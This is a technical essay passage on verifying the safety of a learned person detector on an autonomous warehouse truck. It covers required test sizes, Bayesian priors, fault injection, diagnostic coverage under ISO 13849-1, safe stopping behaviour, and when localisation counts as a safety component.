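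The manufacturer could try to measure the shared misses directly. It would have to examine about 9,500 of the first detector's misses to show that the second detector repeats less than 0.032 per cent of them. The first detector misses once in every 3,200 encounters, so collecting that many misses would take 30 million encounters, the same number as before.

Different types of sensors should miss the same objects less often than two networks using one camera. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) proposes one channel with cameras and another with radar and lidar, each able to drive the vehicle safely without the other. Mud on a lens would disable only one channel. However, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes errors that separating the channels may not prevent. A software delay can affect the data from every sensor, and a calibration error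 can put objects in the wrong place while each sensor appears to work normally.

A developer can at least choose a good pair of detectors with little effort. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured how many objects at least one detector in a group gets right, using images from a driving simulator. No voting rule can exceed that number, because voting can't recover an object that every detector missed.

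### Counting what the assessor already believes

Bayesian methods can shorten the test by including earlier evidence, such as a careful development process or good results from similar products. An assessor could abuse this by choosing a convenient starting belief. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only a few beliefs and calculates with the least favourable probability distribution that fits them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) derives the formulas for software that can fail in two ways.

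Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident before the test that the truck's miss probability is at most 10⁻⁸, ten times better than the target. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10 per cent of belief lies just above 10⁻⁷. After n encounters without a miss, confidence in the target is

0.9 · (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ / [0.9 · (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ + 0.1 · (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 per cent after 8.3 million encounters, which 1,000 trucks would complete in 35 days. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise suggests that high prior confidence could make it feasible to test autonomous vehicles.

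The saving depends on whether the assessor can justify the 90 per cent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests one basis, the share of similar systems that later proved as good as their developers had hoped. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90 per cent, the assessor needs eight comparable detectors, all of which achieved 10⁻⁸. It would take 300 million test encounters to show that even one of them did.

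The first miss also removes the advantage of a prior belief. Suppose the assessor considers any miss probability below 10⁻⁹ impossible. After one miss, the truck needs 54 million encounters in total to regain 95 per cent confidence, more than the 47 million it would need without any prior belief. An excellent detector would hardly ever miss anyone, so under the least favourable distribution a miss is strong evidence that the detector is poor. In one of Salako and Muhammad's cases, confidence falls to zero after a single failure and further testing cannot restore it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) makes the related point that a prior belief can be cautious for one set of observations and not for another.

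### Simulated encounters

The computing time for a test of this size is manageable. An encounter lasts nine images, or 0.9 seconds, so 100 computers could run 30 million encounters through the detector in about three days. Butler and Finelli noted that testing is feasible for a system with few inputs per hour if engineers can test each input quickly. They added that somebody must still decide whether each answer is correct. This is easy in a simulation because the software placed the person in the scene.

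It is harder to show that the detector misses the same people in reality as in simulation. A manufacturer could stage 3,000 real encounters, reproduce each one in the simulator and compare the results. If the detector never missed a real person whom it found in the simulation, the manufacturer could claim that such disagreements occur in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. To lower that limit to one in ten million, it would again need 30 million real encounters.

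The gap can be much wider than that, as with the adversarial T-shirt, whose pattern worked noticeably better in the digital test than on real fabric. That test overstated the danger, but other simulations may understate it.

As Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011, faster computers therefore shift the doubt from the size of the test to whether the equipment and the rule for judging results can be trusted. Suppose an assessor sees a 1 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out some condition, perhaps glare from shrink-wrapped pallets, that causes a miss in one encounter out of 10,000. That doubt alone adds 10⁻⁶ to the expected miss probability, ten times the target, and running more simulated encounters does not reduce it. A simulation is much better at finding misses than at proving they are rare. It can rule out a detector within an afternoon, and a long run without misses can modestly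 strengthen the assessor's prior confidence.

### Staging the hard cases

In most warehouse encounters, the person is upright, in good light and easy to detect, so collecting millions of these encounters seems wasteful. Suppose that people who crouch or are more than half hidden make up 1 per cent of encounters. If every miss occurred among them, the detector could miss one in 100,000 of these people and still meet the overall target. Testing for that rate would take 300,000 staged encounters. At one a minute, ten test tracks running day and night would finish in three weeks.

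This is the largest saving available for a single detector, but it depends entirely on assuming that the detector never misses anyone in the easy cases. Without that assumption, the manufacturer has to divide the permitted misses between the easy and hard cases. If each group gets half, the test needs 600,000 hard encounters and 60 million easy ones, twice as many as the original test. The shortcut works only if other evidence covers the easy cases, for example by showing that a scanner can stop the truck for an upright person.

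The manufacturer also has to know how common hard cases are. If workers crouch in 3 per cent of encounters instead of the assumed 1 per cent, the miss probability is three times as high as calculated. An average over all encounters can also hide a serious weakness. *CUBICS* (2026), a study of a common object detector on road images, found local weaknesses and gaps in the data that did not show in the overall failure rate. Staged tests are the practical way to fill such gaps, and *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) recommends recording rare conditions more often than they occur in service.

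### Misses that nobody recorded

Fleet records may be the cheapest source of encounters, but they can undercount misses because a detector does not log a person it overlooks. A miss usually enters the record only if the truck hits the person or somebody complains. Suppose that in nine out of ten misses the person steps aside and tells nobody. Zero reported misses in 30 million encounters would then show only that reported misses are rarer than one in ten million. All misses could be ten times as frequent, so showing that they too are rarer than one in ten million would take 300 million encounters without a reported miss. The number of encounters is also uncertain if the truck counts only the people it detects.

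Salako and Muhammad show that when logs record only "failure" and don't distinguish false alarms from misses, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their calculations assume that the labels are correct, which is doubtful for fleet data.

Labelling everything by hand is expensive. For road cars, Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that a direct test of perception would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost about a third of Germany's yearly economic output. The truck needs far fewer, but labelling one image from each of 30 million encounters, at five minutes per image, would still take 2.5 million hours.

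### Thirty million encounters that resemble each other

The rule of three assumes that each encounter is an independent draw from the conditions in which the truck will work, but images from one recording are not independent. Patel and Jung tested lidar-based car detectors on 6,019 labelled frames from nuScenes, a collection of street recordings. If those frames were independent and a detector made no errors on them, the test would show an error rate below 0.05 per cent. But the frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and 150 independent scenes without errors can show only that the rate is below 2 per cent.

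The researchers made 240 comparisons to check whether a detector setting chosen under one condition still met its error limit under another. They could answer yes or no in 168 comparisons when they counted frames, but in only 5 when they counted whole recordings. The limit was on false detections, but dependence between frames affects missed objects too. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* gives an example in which the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A test that treats frames as independent would badly underestimate how likely such runs of misses are.

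Counting encounters instead of images solves only part of the problem, because encounters at one site share the same lamps, racks and work clothes. Suppose one warehouse in fifty has a feature that makes the detector miss one person in 1,000. This raises the average miss probability across all warehouses to at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 200 times the target. If the 1,000 trucks work at 40 sites, there is a 45 per cent chance that none has the feature, and the fleet could then complete its 30 million encounters without a miss. The manufacturer would need 149 sites to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with the feature.

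The same arithmetic applies to clothing and posture. If one worker in fifty has a particular characteristic, a staged test with 20 assistants has a 67 per cent chance of including nobody who has it, however often the assistants walk past the truck. Published data are of limited help. Salako and Muhammad cite studies in which the best pedestrian detectors kept making errors across several collections of street scenes, but street scenes poorly represent situations such as a worker crouching behind a pallet.

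A change of surroundings can also raise error rates without affecting the usual quality scores. When Patel and Jung used a setting chosen in clear weather in rain, the average share of false detections per frame rose from 9 to 17 per cent. A standard score for how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections stayed about the same. The rain recordings came from only 24 scenes, some in different places, so rain may not be the cause. The exact cause hardly matters to a truck manufacturer, because a new warehouse will also differ from the test site in several ways at once.

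The ISO/IEC draft standard on statistical robustness tests addresses this in general terms. Test data must represent the intended conditions and cover them as far as possible, and developers should keep the test data independent of the training data. After deployment, the operator must regularly collect new data and repeat the assessment. The draft sets no minimum number of sites, people or encounters.

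### What would settle the matter

People who would leave safety to conventional sensors can take these numbers as a good reason to let the scanner stop the truck, but they have no count of missed workers for the scanner either and rely instead on the argument from its test cylinder. Supporters of measured error rates can reply that a large fleet could demonstrate PL d, though a prototype could not. Security researchers can object that even a perfect record over 30 million ordinary encounters would leave the risk from a printed pattern unknown, because few or none of those people would have worn one. Advocates of a structured safety argument would combine a shorter test with other evidence. This is reasonable as long as the argument states how much of the confidence comes from each source, though at present most of that confidence would have to come from judgement.

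The most useful new evidence would come from trucks that still rely on the scanner to stop them, while the learned detector runs alongside without controlling anything. A thousand such trucks at 150 or more sites, with the detector's weights frozen, could collect the 30 million encounters in about four months of continuous driving without exposing anyone to the detector's errors. Each time the scanner stopped a truck and the detector detected nobody, a person would check the recording. If things other than people also stopped each truck ten times an hour, and each check took ten seconds, checking would take about 50 person-years. If reviewers overlooked one miss in twenty, collecting about 5 per cent more encounters would make up for it.

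The scanner cannot detect a person above its scan plane, so some sites would need ceiling cameras or tags on workers' clothing to count those encounters. It also triggers the brakes about half a second before the detector would have had to respond. If the detector has not responded by then, nobody can know for certain whether it would have done so in time, and a cautious assessor would count the case as a miss. With no misses in 30 million encounters, the manufacturer could claim PL d for the detector, leaving aside failures of the controller and brakes. With one, two or three misses it could claim only PL c, and with four it could claim neither level.

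## Does the robot stop safely when a part fails?

Counting the people a detector misses measures its accuracy only while its camera, computer and software all work. Over several years in a warehouse, dust settles on the truck's lens, a knock turns the camera in its bracket, a memory cell changes its value and a process hangs. Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires resilience to such faults. A sound part may run for decades before it fails, so engineers test for resilience by causing the faults themselves, a method called fault injection.

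### The steps of a campaign

In *The Art of Fault Injection*, Benso and Di Carlo (2011) divide a fault-injection campaign into the faults, the system's activity while each fault is present, the signals the tester records, and the measures the tester calculates from them. Each fault has a type, a place and a time, and the combinations soon become too many to try. Suppose the truck's detector has ten million weights of 32 bits each. If each fault flips one bit before one of the images in an hour of driving, there are more than eleven trillion possible faults, so the tester has to draw a sample.

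What is happening around the robot when a part fails matters as much as the fault itself. A black camera image does no harm in an empty aisle, so the test needs a person or a dummy to step out while the fault is present. Suppose the detector's process hangs just as a person appears, and a watchdog (a timer that triggers the brakes when messages stop arriving) reacts after 0.5 seconds. If the person is three metres ahead, the truck has 0.95 seconds before it must brake, so it stops in time. At two metres, it has 0.28 seconds and hits the person, even though the watchdog worked as designed.

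The tester compares each run with a fault-free run from the same starting point and assigns it to one of three classes: no effect, detected with a safe stop, or undetected and dangerous. A stop that comes too late belongs in the last class. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022), which injects permanent faults into graphics processors, has one class for faults that leave the output unchanged and another for crashes and hangs. On the truck, a crash is safe only if another device detects that the output has stopped and applies the brakes.

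If an injected fault never takes effect, the test run can look just like one in which the robot tolerated the fault. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether the fault occurred in each simulated run. Its tests on robot arms covered all 74 possible combinations of task, control software and fault type, but yielded valid evidence for only 63.

Testers can inject faults into the physical robot, into a simulation, or into the robot's software while it runs. Physical injection, such as smearing grease on a lens or irradiating a chip, is the most realistic but can reach only some parts of the robot. A simulation can inject faults into any part it models, but its results are only as accurate as the model. Software injection is flexible and cheap, but it can change only what software can access.

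### Faults in the sensors

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* comes with a free toolkit of 94 injection routines, 41 of them for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four levels of severity and can disturb a run of consecutive images or scans. The toolkit also labels every disturbed image, so a tester can check whether a monitor raised its alarm at the right moment. On the truck, the most relevant faults would work like this:

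| Fault | How to inject it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | Film on the glass, or a blurred patch in the image | Hides a person in one part of the view |
| Dead pixels | Set pixels to black | Harmless singly, but a dead block can cover a distant person |
| Lost laser returns | Delete some of the beams from each scan | An obstacle disappears |
| Miscalibration | Turn the camera in its bracket | The truck puts people in the wrong place |
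| Delay | Hold images back in a queue | The truck reacts to where people were |

A slight tilt of the camera can make people seem farther away than they are. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the floor and the software estimates distance from where a person's feet appear in the image. If the camera tilts by two degrees, a person three metres away may seem to be 3.3 metres away, and one six metres away may seem to be seven metres away. The detector still finds both people, so the detection score does not change.

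*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) models dirt on the lidar, interference from other vehicles' lidars, beams lost through wear, and a housing tilted or displaced by rough roads. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) tests a simulated model racing car with several lidar faults at once. Scans have random distance errors of about 5 centimetres and arrive 200 milliseconds late, and 30 per cent are missing. The delay alone would add 30 centimetres to the truck's stopping distance.

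In that experiment, the software fills each gap by resending the previous scan. The receiving program still gets messages at the usual rate, so a watchdog that checks only whether messages arrive will not detect the gaps. It would have to check when the sensor took each scan.

### Faults in chips and software

A network often stores each weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the order of magnitude and 23 for the digits. If a weight is 0.01, flipping its lowest bit changes it by less than a billionth. Flipping the highest bit of the order of magnitude changes the weight to 3.4 × 10³⁶. Some robot computers use 8-bit whole numbers instead, so a single flip can change a stored value by at most half its range.

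A flipped weight stays wrong until the software reloads it, so it affects every image of an encounter. The network recalculates its activations, which are intermediate results, for each new image. If a flipped activation spoils one of the nine images in which the truck could detect a person, the truck can still use the other eight.

Li et al. and Reagen et al. did early simulation studies of such flips in trained networks. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), which reviews this work, also cites a demonstration that flipping one of the top bits of a weight can make a network's output nearly random. Researchers then built reusable tools such as PyTorchFI, which changes the values at listed positions in a network as each layer runs (*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, 2022). An extension in *Large-Scale Application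 of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) adds support for object detectors and checks for infinite or invalid numbers, which are among the few signs of a computing error that software can detect without knowing the right answer.

Other tools measure how faults affect the whole vehicle. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) injected faults into a simulated car and counted traffic violations per kilometre. *MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) flipped one bit per flight in the software of a simulated drone, with 100 flights for each program. Faults in planning and control lengthened flights by up to 57 per cent and lowered the success rate by up to 8 per cent, while faults in most of the perception programs had little effect. The perception result may not apply to a learned person detector. The drone's perception built a three-dimensional map of occupied space, so when one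 cell was corrupted, its neighbours still marked the obstacle, whereas a detector may mark a person with only a single box.

Many robots run on ROS 2, a framework in which separate processes, called nodes, exchange messages. This makes software faults easy to inject. In *ROS Help Desk* (2025), an extra node between a simulated mobile robot's sensors and its navigation software adds noise to messages, delays them or drops some. A script also kills chosen nodes. A watchdog can detect a killed node more easily than a hung one, because the killed node's messages stop. If a node hangs after handing its last result to another program, that program may keep using the result indefinitely.

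### Diagnostic coverage and the architecture categories

Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, the DGUV handbook, give the formula for diagnostic coverage (DC) as

DC = Σλ_DD / (Σλ_DD + Σλ_DU)

where λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the system detects and λ_DU the rate of those it does not. ISO 13849-1 sorts the result into bands. Coverage below 60 per cent counts as none, 60 to below 90 per cent as low, 90 to below 99 per cent as medium, and 99 per cent or more as high.

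The standard combines these bands with five architecture categories:

| Category | Structure | Coverage | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel built on basic safety principles | None | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | None | c |
| 2 | One channel, with separate equipment that tests it | Low or medium | d |
| 3 | Two channels; no single fault disables the function | Low or medium | e |
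| 4 | Two channels; an accumulation of undetected faults does not disable it either | High | e |

The truck's people-detection function must meet performance level (PL) d, which requires a category 2, 3 or 4 architecture. Two networks that share one camera do not meet category 3, because a single fault, such as a cracked lens, disables both.

Category 2 requires frequent tests, because a person may arrive between the failure and the next test. Hauke and colleagues consider it sufficient to test 100 times as often as the function has to act. At ten encounters an hour, that means a test every 3.6 seconds. Testing only 25 times as often, or every 14.4 seconds, raises the probability of failure by about 10 per cent. A test during the encounter is also acceptable if it can still stop the truck in time.

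A detected failure counts toward coverage only if the system also reaches a safe state in time. In category 2, this requires a second way to cut the drive in case the normal one has failed. If a safe state is impossible, a warning may be enough up to PL c, but not for the truck's PL d. The test equipment may be less reliable than the channel it tests, but in the simplified method its dangerous failure rate should be no more than twice the channel's.

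### A small campaign on the truck's camera

Suppose a tester injects each of five kinds of fault into a truck 200 times, and each time moves a dummy into its path three metres ahead. The tester then repeats each run with the monitors switched off. A monitor's stop counts as detecting a dangerous fault only if the truck hits the dummy in the repeat run. Without this check, every alarm about a harmless bit flip would raise the coverage. The last column shows assumed failure rates from service records.

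| Fault | No effect | Detected, safe stop | Undetected, dangerous | Faults per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0 | 200 | 0 | 5 |
| Frozen image | 0 | 120 | 80 | 1 |
| Dirty lens | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Camera turned in its bracket | 120 | 0 | 80 | 4 |
| Flipped bit in a weight | 188 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

The monitors detected 368 of the 592 dangerous runs, or 62 per cent. The coverage formula uses failure rates rather than run counts, and a lens gets dirty 20 times as often as an image freezes. Multiplying each fault's rate by its share of detected and undetected runs gives 10.0 detected and 8.2 undetected dangerous failures per million hours. Coverage is therefore 10.0 / 18.2, or 55 per cent, which counts as none, whereas 62 per cent would have counted as low. The undetected failures alone put the function in the band for PL b.

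If the manufacturer adds a dirt monitor that detects 95 of the 100 dangerous cases of a dirty lens instead of 40, coverage rises to 85 per cent and undetected failures fall to 2.7 per million hours, which is PL c. PL d requires fewer than one undetected failure per million hours, which means coverage above 94.5 per cent. The turned camera still prevents this, because it alone accounts for 1.6 undetected failures per million hours.

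The result also depends on what counts as a fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that road vehicle standards treat dirt and weather as limits on performance rather than as faults in the strict sense. If the manufacturer removed the dirty lens from the original table, coverage would rise from 55 to 73 per cent without any change to the truck. The manufacturer can legitimately move dirt to another part of the safety case, provided the 6 undetected failures per million hours it causes are counted there.

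### How many injections are enough

*Statistical Fault Injection* objected that published campaigns with random samples never quantified the confidence in their results, and proposed a way to calculate it. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, give the formula for the sample size as

n = N / (1 + e² · (N − 1) / (t² · p · (1 − p)))

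N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t is a constant for the confidence level (1.96 for 95 per cent) and p is the expected share of faults with the outcome of interest. Setting p to 0.5 gives the largest sample, so it is the cautious choice. When N is very large, a margin of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 9,600 injections. At one staged encounter a minute, these would take nearly a week of non-stop testing. The 200 injections per fault in the truck's campaign give each share a margin of error of up to seven percentage points.

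A margin of one percentage point is too wide for the top band, where at most 1 per cent of dangerous failures may go undetected. To show coverage of at least 99 per cent for one kind of fault, with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs 299 dangerous injections, all of them detected. Only 12 of the truck's 200 bit flips were dangerous, so getting 299 dangerous ones would take about 5,000 flips.

The formula also assumes that every fault in the sample has the same chance of causing a failure. Ruospo and colleagues point out that this is untrue inside a network, where the layer and the bit position make a large difference. A sample of 16,625 faults described their small image classifier as a whole, but only 27 of those faults were in its first layer, far too few to judge that layer. Sampling each bit position in each layer separately took 4.9 million injections, which the researchers cut to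 about 208,000 by estimating beforehand which bits mattered. They checked the results by injecting all 17.2 million possible faults, which took 37 days. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) also groups the values by size, because the same bit flip affects large and small numbers differently. This needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier sampling method.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, dangerous combinations of faults and situations. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used a learned model to select faults and traffic situations likely to cause harm. Their tool found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. These faults show developers what to repair, but they cannot be used in the coverage formula because they were selected for being dangerous.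 The truck's manufacturer needs a targeted search during development and a random sample to calculate the final coverage figure.

### Black images and frozen images

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, compared two camera faults on simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. One camera looked at the scene and another sat on the wrist. The researchers replaced one camera's images with black ones or kept repeating the last good image, and ran 150 trials per condition to measure the physical effects. These are the results for one model, π0.5, with the fault in the wrist camera from the start:

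| | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 21 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Other objects moved by more than 2 cm | 5 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Sustained contact force above 100 newtons | 0 per cent | 36 per cent |

A black image and a frozen image both ruin the task, but only the frozen one often makes the arm push hard against things. A black image changes the arm's movements at once. With a frozen image, the commands stayed almost normal for the first second, then drifted until they were unrelated to the correct ones after two and a half to four seconds. A monitor that checks for odd arm movements would therefore detect a frozen image late.

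Training with black images raised the model's success rate with a frozen scene camera from 3 to 53 per cent, but in some conditions the trained arm touched other objects more often. A manufacturer that measured only completed tasks would have seen the improvement and missed the extra contact. Tian and colleagues also recorded 82 runs that completed the task despite a safety violation, such as one arm letting go of an object before the other was ready to take it.

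An error in the motion controller's estimate of the arm's position can do more harm than an error in the position reported to the model. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), one model still completed 97 per cent of its tasks when the reported position was completely wrong, apparently because it located the arm by camera. A 2-centimetre error in the controller's estimate cut success from 96 to 47 per cent. Further training on altered images did not help against faults that leave the image unchanged.

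### Self-tests and components that report no error

The self-tests in a certified scanner check for a known set of physical causes. For example, the scanner can detect dirt on its own window by comparing how much light passes through with how much should. Similar tests work for much of what surrounds a neural network. A checksum over the stored weights reveals a flipped bit, and a stored test picture with a known answer reveals a damaged processor. A counter in each image reveals repeated images if the camera itself adds the number. If a later program adds it, a frozen image can get a new number each time it repeats.

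None of these tests checks the full path from the scene in front of the camera to the detector's output. The network classifies the stored picture correctly even when the lens is filthy, because that picture never passes through the lens. If the dirt hides a person, the network outputs "no person", which is a normal result and raises no error. To catch that mistake, the monitor would have to determine whether somebody is in the aisle, which is the detector's task.

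Monitors can avoid this problem by comparing the camera with another source. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the images from a simulated robot arm with its joint positions and recent commands. If the arm has moved but the picture has not changed, the picture is probably old. In every trial with repeated frozen images, the monitor brought the arm to a controlled halt. The truck could do the same with its wheel sensors, but only while it is moving, because a parked truck's camera should show a nearly constant picture. The truck should therefore confirm that the image is live before it picks up speed.

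Dirt on a lens is harder to detect. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, built a simple monitor for surveillance cameras that reacts to a covered lens or an abrupt change of light. On one test collection, it detected 67 per cent of the disturbances it was designed for and only 1.6 per cent of the others. It raised no false alarms in nine camera-hours, but a test that short can show with 95 per cent confidence only that they occur less than once every three camera-hours. Even counting only the faults it targets, the monitor would barely reach the band for low coverage.

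Agents that plan a robot's work can also receive false success messages. *BT-Agent* (2026) injects cases in which the robot's position is out of date or jumps without notice, or a skill reports success after stopping short. The remedy is again an independent check, such as a switch that confirms the pallet is on the forks.

A manufacturer can therefore use the existing self-tests to claim diagnostic coverage of the camera's electronics, the computer and the messages between them in the truck's own safety function. To claim the same coverage for the whole path from lens to decision, it would also need fault-injection results for dirt and displacement. Where the scanner still controls stopping, most of these faults are harmless.

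### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Most studies of computing faults flip a single bit. Benso and Di Carlo give one good reason for this, that such flips are a growing cause of failures in real chips, and one bad reason, that they are the easiest fault to inject. They add that researchers often choose whatever fault their equipment supports, and admit to having made most of the mistakes they criticise.

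Bires and colleagues acknowledge that real hardware faults can change several bits at once, or related bits in different places, but they don't study such faults. They want to compare sampling methods, and a simple, fully known set of faults is enough for that. This is a reasonable choice for their purpose, but it doesn't help a manufacturer who wants to use the resulting failure share for a product.

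*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares injected faults with what happens when graphics processors run neural networks in a neutron beam. Some of the injected faults affect a whole group of parallel calculations, because a graphics processor carries out the same instruction on many values at once. Beam tests are the most realistic, but they need a special facility and the finished chip. For robot software, *CREATE* (2026) uses a method between simple fault injection and beam testing. It flips bits uniformly to study the networks in general, then uses a table of error patterns for chips running at low voltage.

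The same doubt applies to sensor faults, because the 94 routines in the sensor toolkit imitate the symptoms of faults and are not based on measurements of broken devices. Suh and colleagues repeated part of their campaign on a real arm, with ten trials per condition. Wrist-camera faults again made every trial fail. When the image froze, the simulated arm had moved closer to its joint limits, but the real arm did not do so consistently. When the scene camera's image was black, the real arm completed nine of ten trials, compared with 29 per cent in simulation, although the tasks were different.

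How realistic an imitated fault must be depends on the purpose of the test. A crude imitation is enough to find out whether the truck has any defence against a frozen image, because a truck that fails this test will probably fail with a real freeze too. Coverage is a share of real failures, so estimating it requires faults and fault rates that match those in service. For software bugs, *IBIR* (2020) suggests checking the match by whether an injected bug and a real one make the same tests fail. Similarly, a truck manufacturer could keep the recordings from every camera that breaks down in the field and check whether the imitation disturbs the detector in the same images. None of the campaigns described here used an industrial truck, so even approximate rates would have to come from the manufacturer's own service records.

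### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually safe for a truck on a level floor, but on a ramp it is safe only if the brakes hold without power. Hard braking can throw goods from a tall load into the aisle. A truck that stops in a doorway may block an escape route or keep a fire door open. A forklift driver following at the same speed, with equally good brakes and a one-second reaction time, must stay at least 1.5 metres behind the truck to avoid hitting it.

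A robot arm that freezes while pressing a worker's hand against a table keeps pressing, so it has to release the force or back away. An arm that cuts the power to its gripper may drop what it holds, and a drone that shuts down in the air will fall. Hsiao and colleagues therefore had their drone repeat a suspicious calculation instead of shutting down. In the best case, this rescued every flight that would otherwise have failed. Repeating the calculation works after a brief bit flip, but a permanently damaged chip may produce the same wrong result again.

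*Failing Gracefully* (2026) presents a simulator for studying how a robot should respond to a failure. The simulator injects sudden or gradual failures of motors, sensors, grippers and power supply. A slowly failing battery gives the truck time to reach a parking bay, but a broken drive shaft does not. Yu and colleagues make a similar distinction for camera faults. Their robot continues with caution if the images are only late and halts if they stop changing.

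The truck could crawl out of a doorway after losing its camera, as long as the scanner still works. At 0.3 metres per second it stops in about 14 centimetres, including the distance it travels before the brakes are triggered. If the scanner has failed, the truck must stay where it is until somebody moves it. The tester should repeat the injections on ramps, in doorways and with a full load, because a stop that is safe in the aisle may be dangerous under those conditions.

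## When is a navigation error a safety failure?

A truck that has to behave differently on a ramp or in a doorway usually relies on its localisation software alone to determine when it is there. If the estimated position is wrong, the truck can follow the wrong rule for its location even when its scanner and brakes work properly. Engineers disagree about whether this makes localisation part of the safety system.

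### Navigation as a convenience

In many mobile robots, navigation is not part of the safety calculation. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection*, part of a robot manual, describes the usual arrangement, in which the robot's speed determines the protective field and safety laser scanners trigger the stop. This requires no map, so if the robot's position estimate is 30 centimetres off and it heads for a rack upright, the scanners still stop it.

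On this view, a navigation error causes delay, because a pallet arrives late or somebody has to restart the truck. The manufacturer can therefore let learned software choose the routes and can update that software as often as it likes. The argument is strong when the truck runs on a level floor and its speed and protective fields do not depend on its location.

### Where the scanner cannot help

A loading dock is the clearest counterexample. The scanner scans horizontally about 15 centimetres above the floor, and there is nothing at that height beyond the edge of the dock, so the protective field stays clear and the truck keeps driving. Unless the site has a kerb or the truck has a sensor that detects drops, only the position estimate keeps the truck from falling over the edge.

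On a ramp, the scanner works but its field may be too short. Going down a 5 per cent slope, gravity cancels about half of the truck's braking deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance from 1.5 metres per second grows from 1.6 to about 2.7 metres, longer than the 2.3-metre field calculated for a level floor. A truck that uses its map to slow down for ramps will not slow down if its navigation system wrongly places it off the ramp.

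Speed zones have the same weakness. Suppose the operator limits the truck to 0.5 metres per second at a blind corner, so that it can stop for a person who steps out one metre ahead. If the truck's position estimate wrongly places it short of the corner and it drives at full speed, it hits that person, even if the scanner responds perfectly.

Safety depends most directly on navigation where the truck switches its scanner off. According to the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, this is necessary at transfer points, gates and the entrances to narrow aisles, because the surroundings would otherwise trigger a stop. The company says that ISO 3691-4 and ISO 13849-1 then require the truck to determine its position to PL d. All About Industries also reports that safety scanners on mobile robots must cover localisation, up to PL d. Both texts promote products for this purpose, but the requirement makes sense,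 because a truck that miscalculates its position as a transfer point would switch its scanner off in the wrong place.

Some developers want to go further and replace fixed safety equipment with zones drawn in software. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *SafeInLoc*, designed for factories whose layouts change frequently, combines camera-based detection of people and objects with radio localisation. In such a system, a position error of one metre effectively moves the boundary of a danger zone by one metre, so safety depends on accurate localisation.

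The truck standard is moving in this direction. The current edition, from 2023, acknowledges in its scope that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safety, and deals with the associated hazards through site preparation. DIN's *Flurförderzeuge* (2026), the German edition of a draft revision, has clauses on "critical edges", presumably drops such as the dock, for both the truck and the site. It lists localisation signals among those that may help to mute the scanner. A new annex gives a method for showing that a localisation system reaches PL b when the truck relies on it to keep its distance from walls and racks, where a person could be crushed if the gap is too narrow.

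PL b is two levels below the PL d that Pepperl+Fuchs gives for muting. The difference is plausible because a truck that drifts towards a rack still has an active scanner covering the path ahead, whereas a truck whose scanner is muted does not.

### Three cases under the legal definition

The AI Act's definition has two tests, the component's purpose (automation or convenience alone does not count, under recital 7 of the 2026 amendment) and the consequences of its failure. Applied to a learned component with three different tasks on the truck, they give these results:

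| Task | Is its purpose to reduce risk? | Would its failure endanger anyone? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route | No | No, if other functions keep the truck out of dangerous areas | Probably not |
| Supplying the position for a speed limit by zone | Yes at a blind corner; no if the limit only smooths traffic | Yes at a blind corner, whatever the stated purpose | Yes at a blind corner |
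| Keeping clear of the dock edge | Yes | Yes, unless a kerb or drop sensor would stop the truck | Yes; with a kerb, it depends on the stated purpose |

Route choice is harder to classify because the second test also covers danger to property. The test is better read as applying only when the failure itself creates the danger, since a literal reading would make almost any route planner a safety component. For example, a truck on an unsuitable route might scrape goods that jut out above the scan plane, but this could also happen on a suitable route, so the weakness is in the scanner's coverage.

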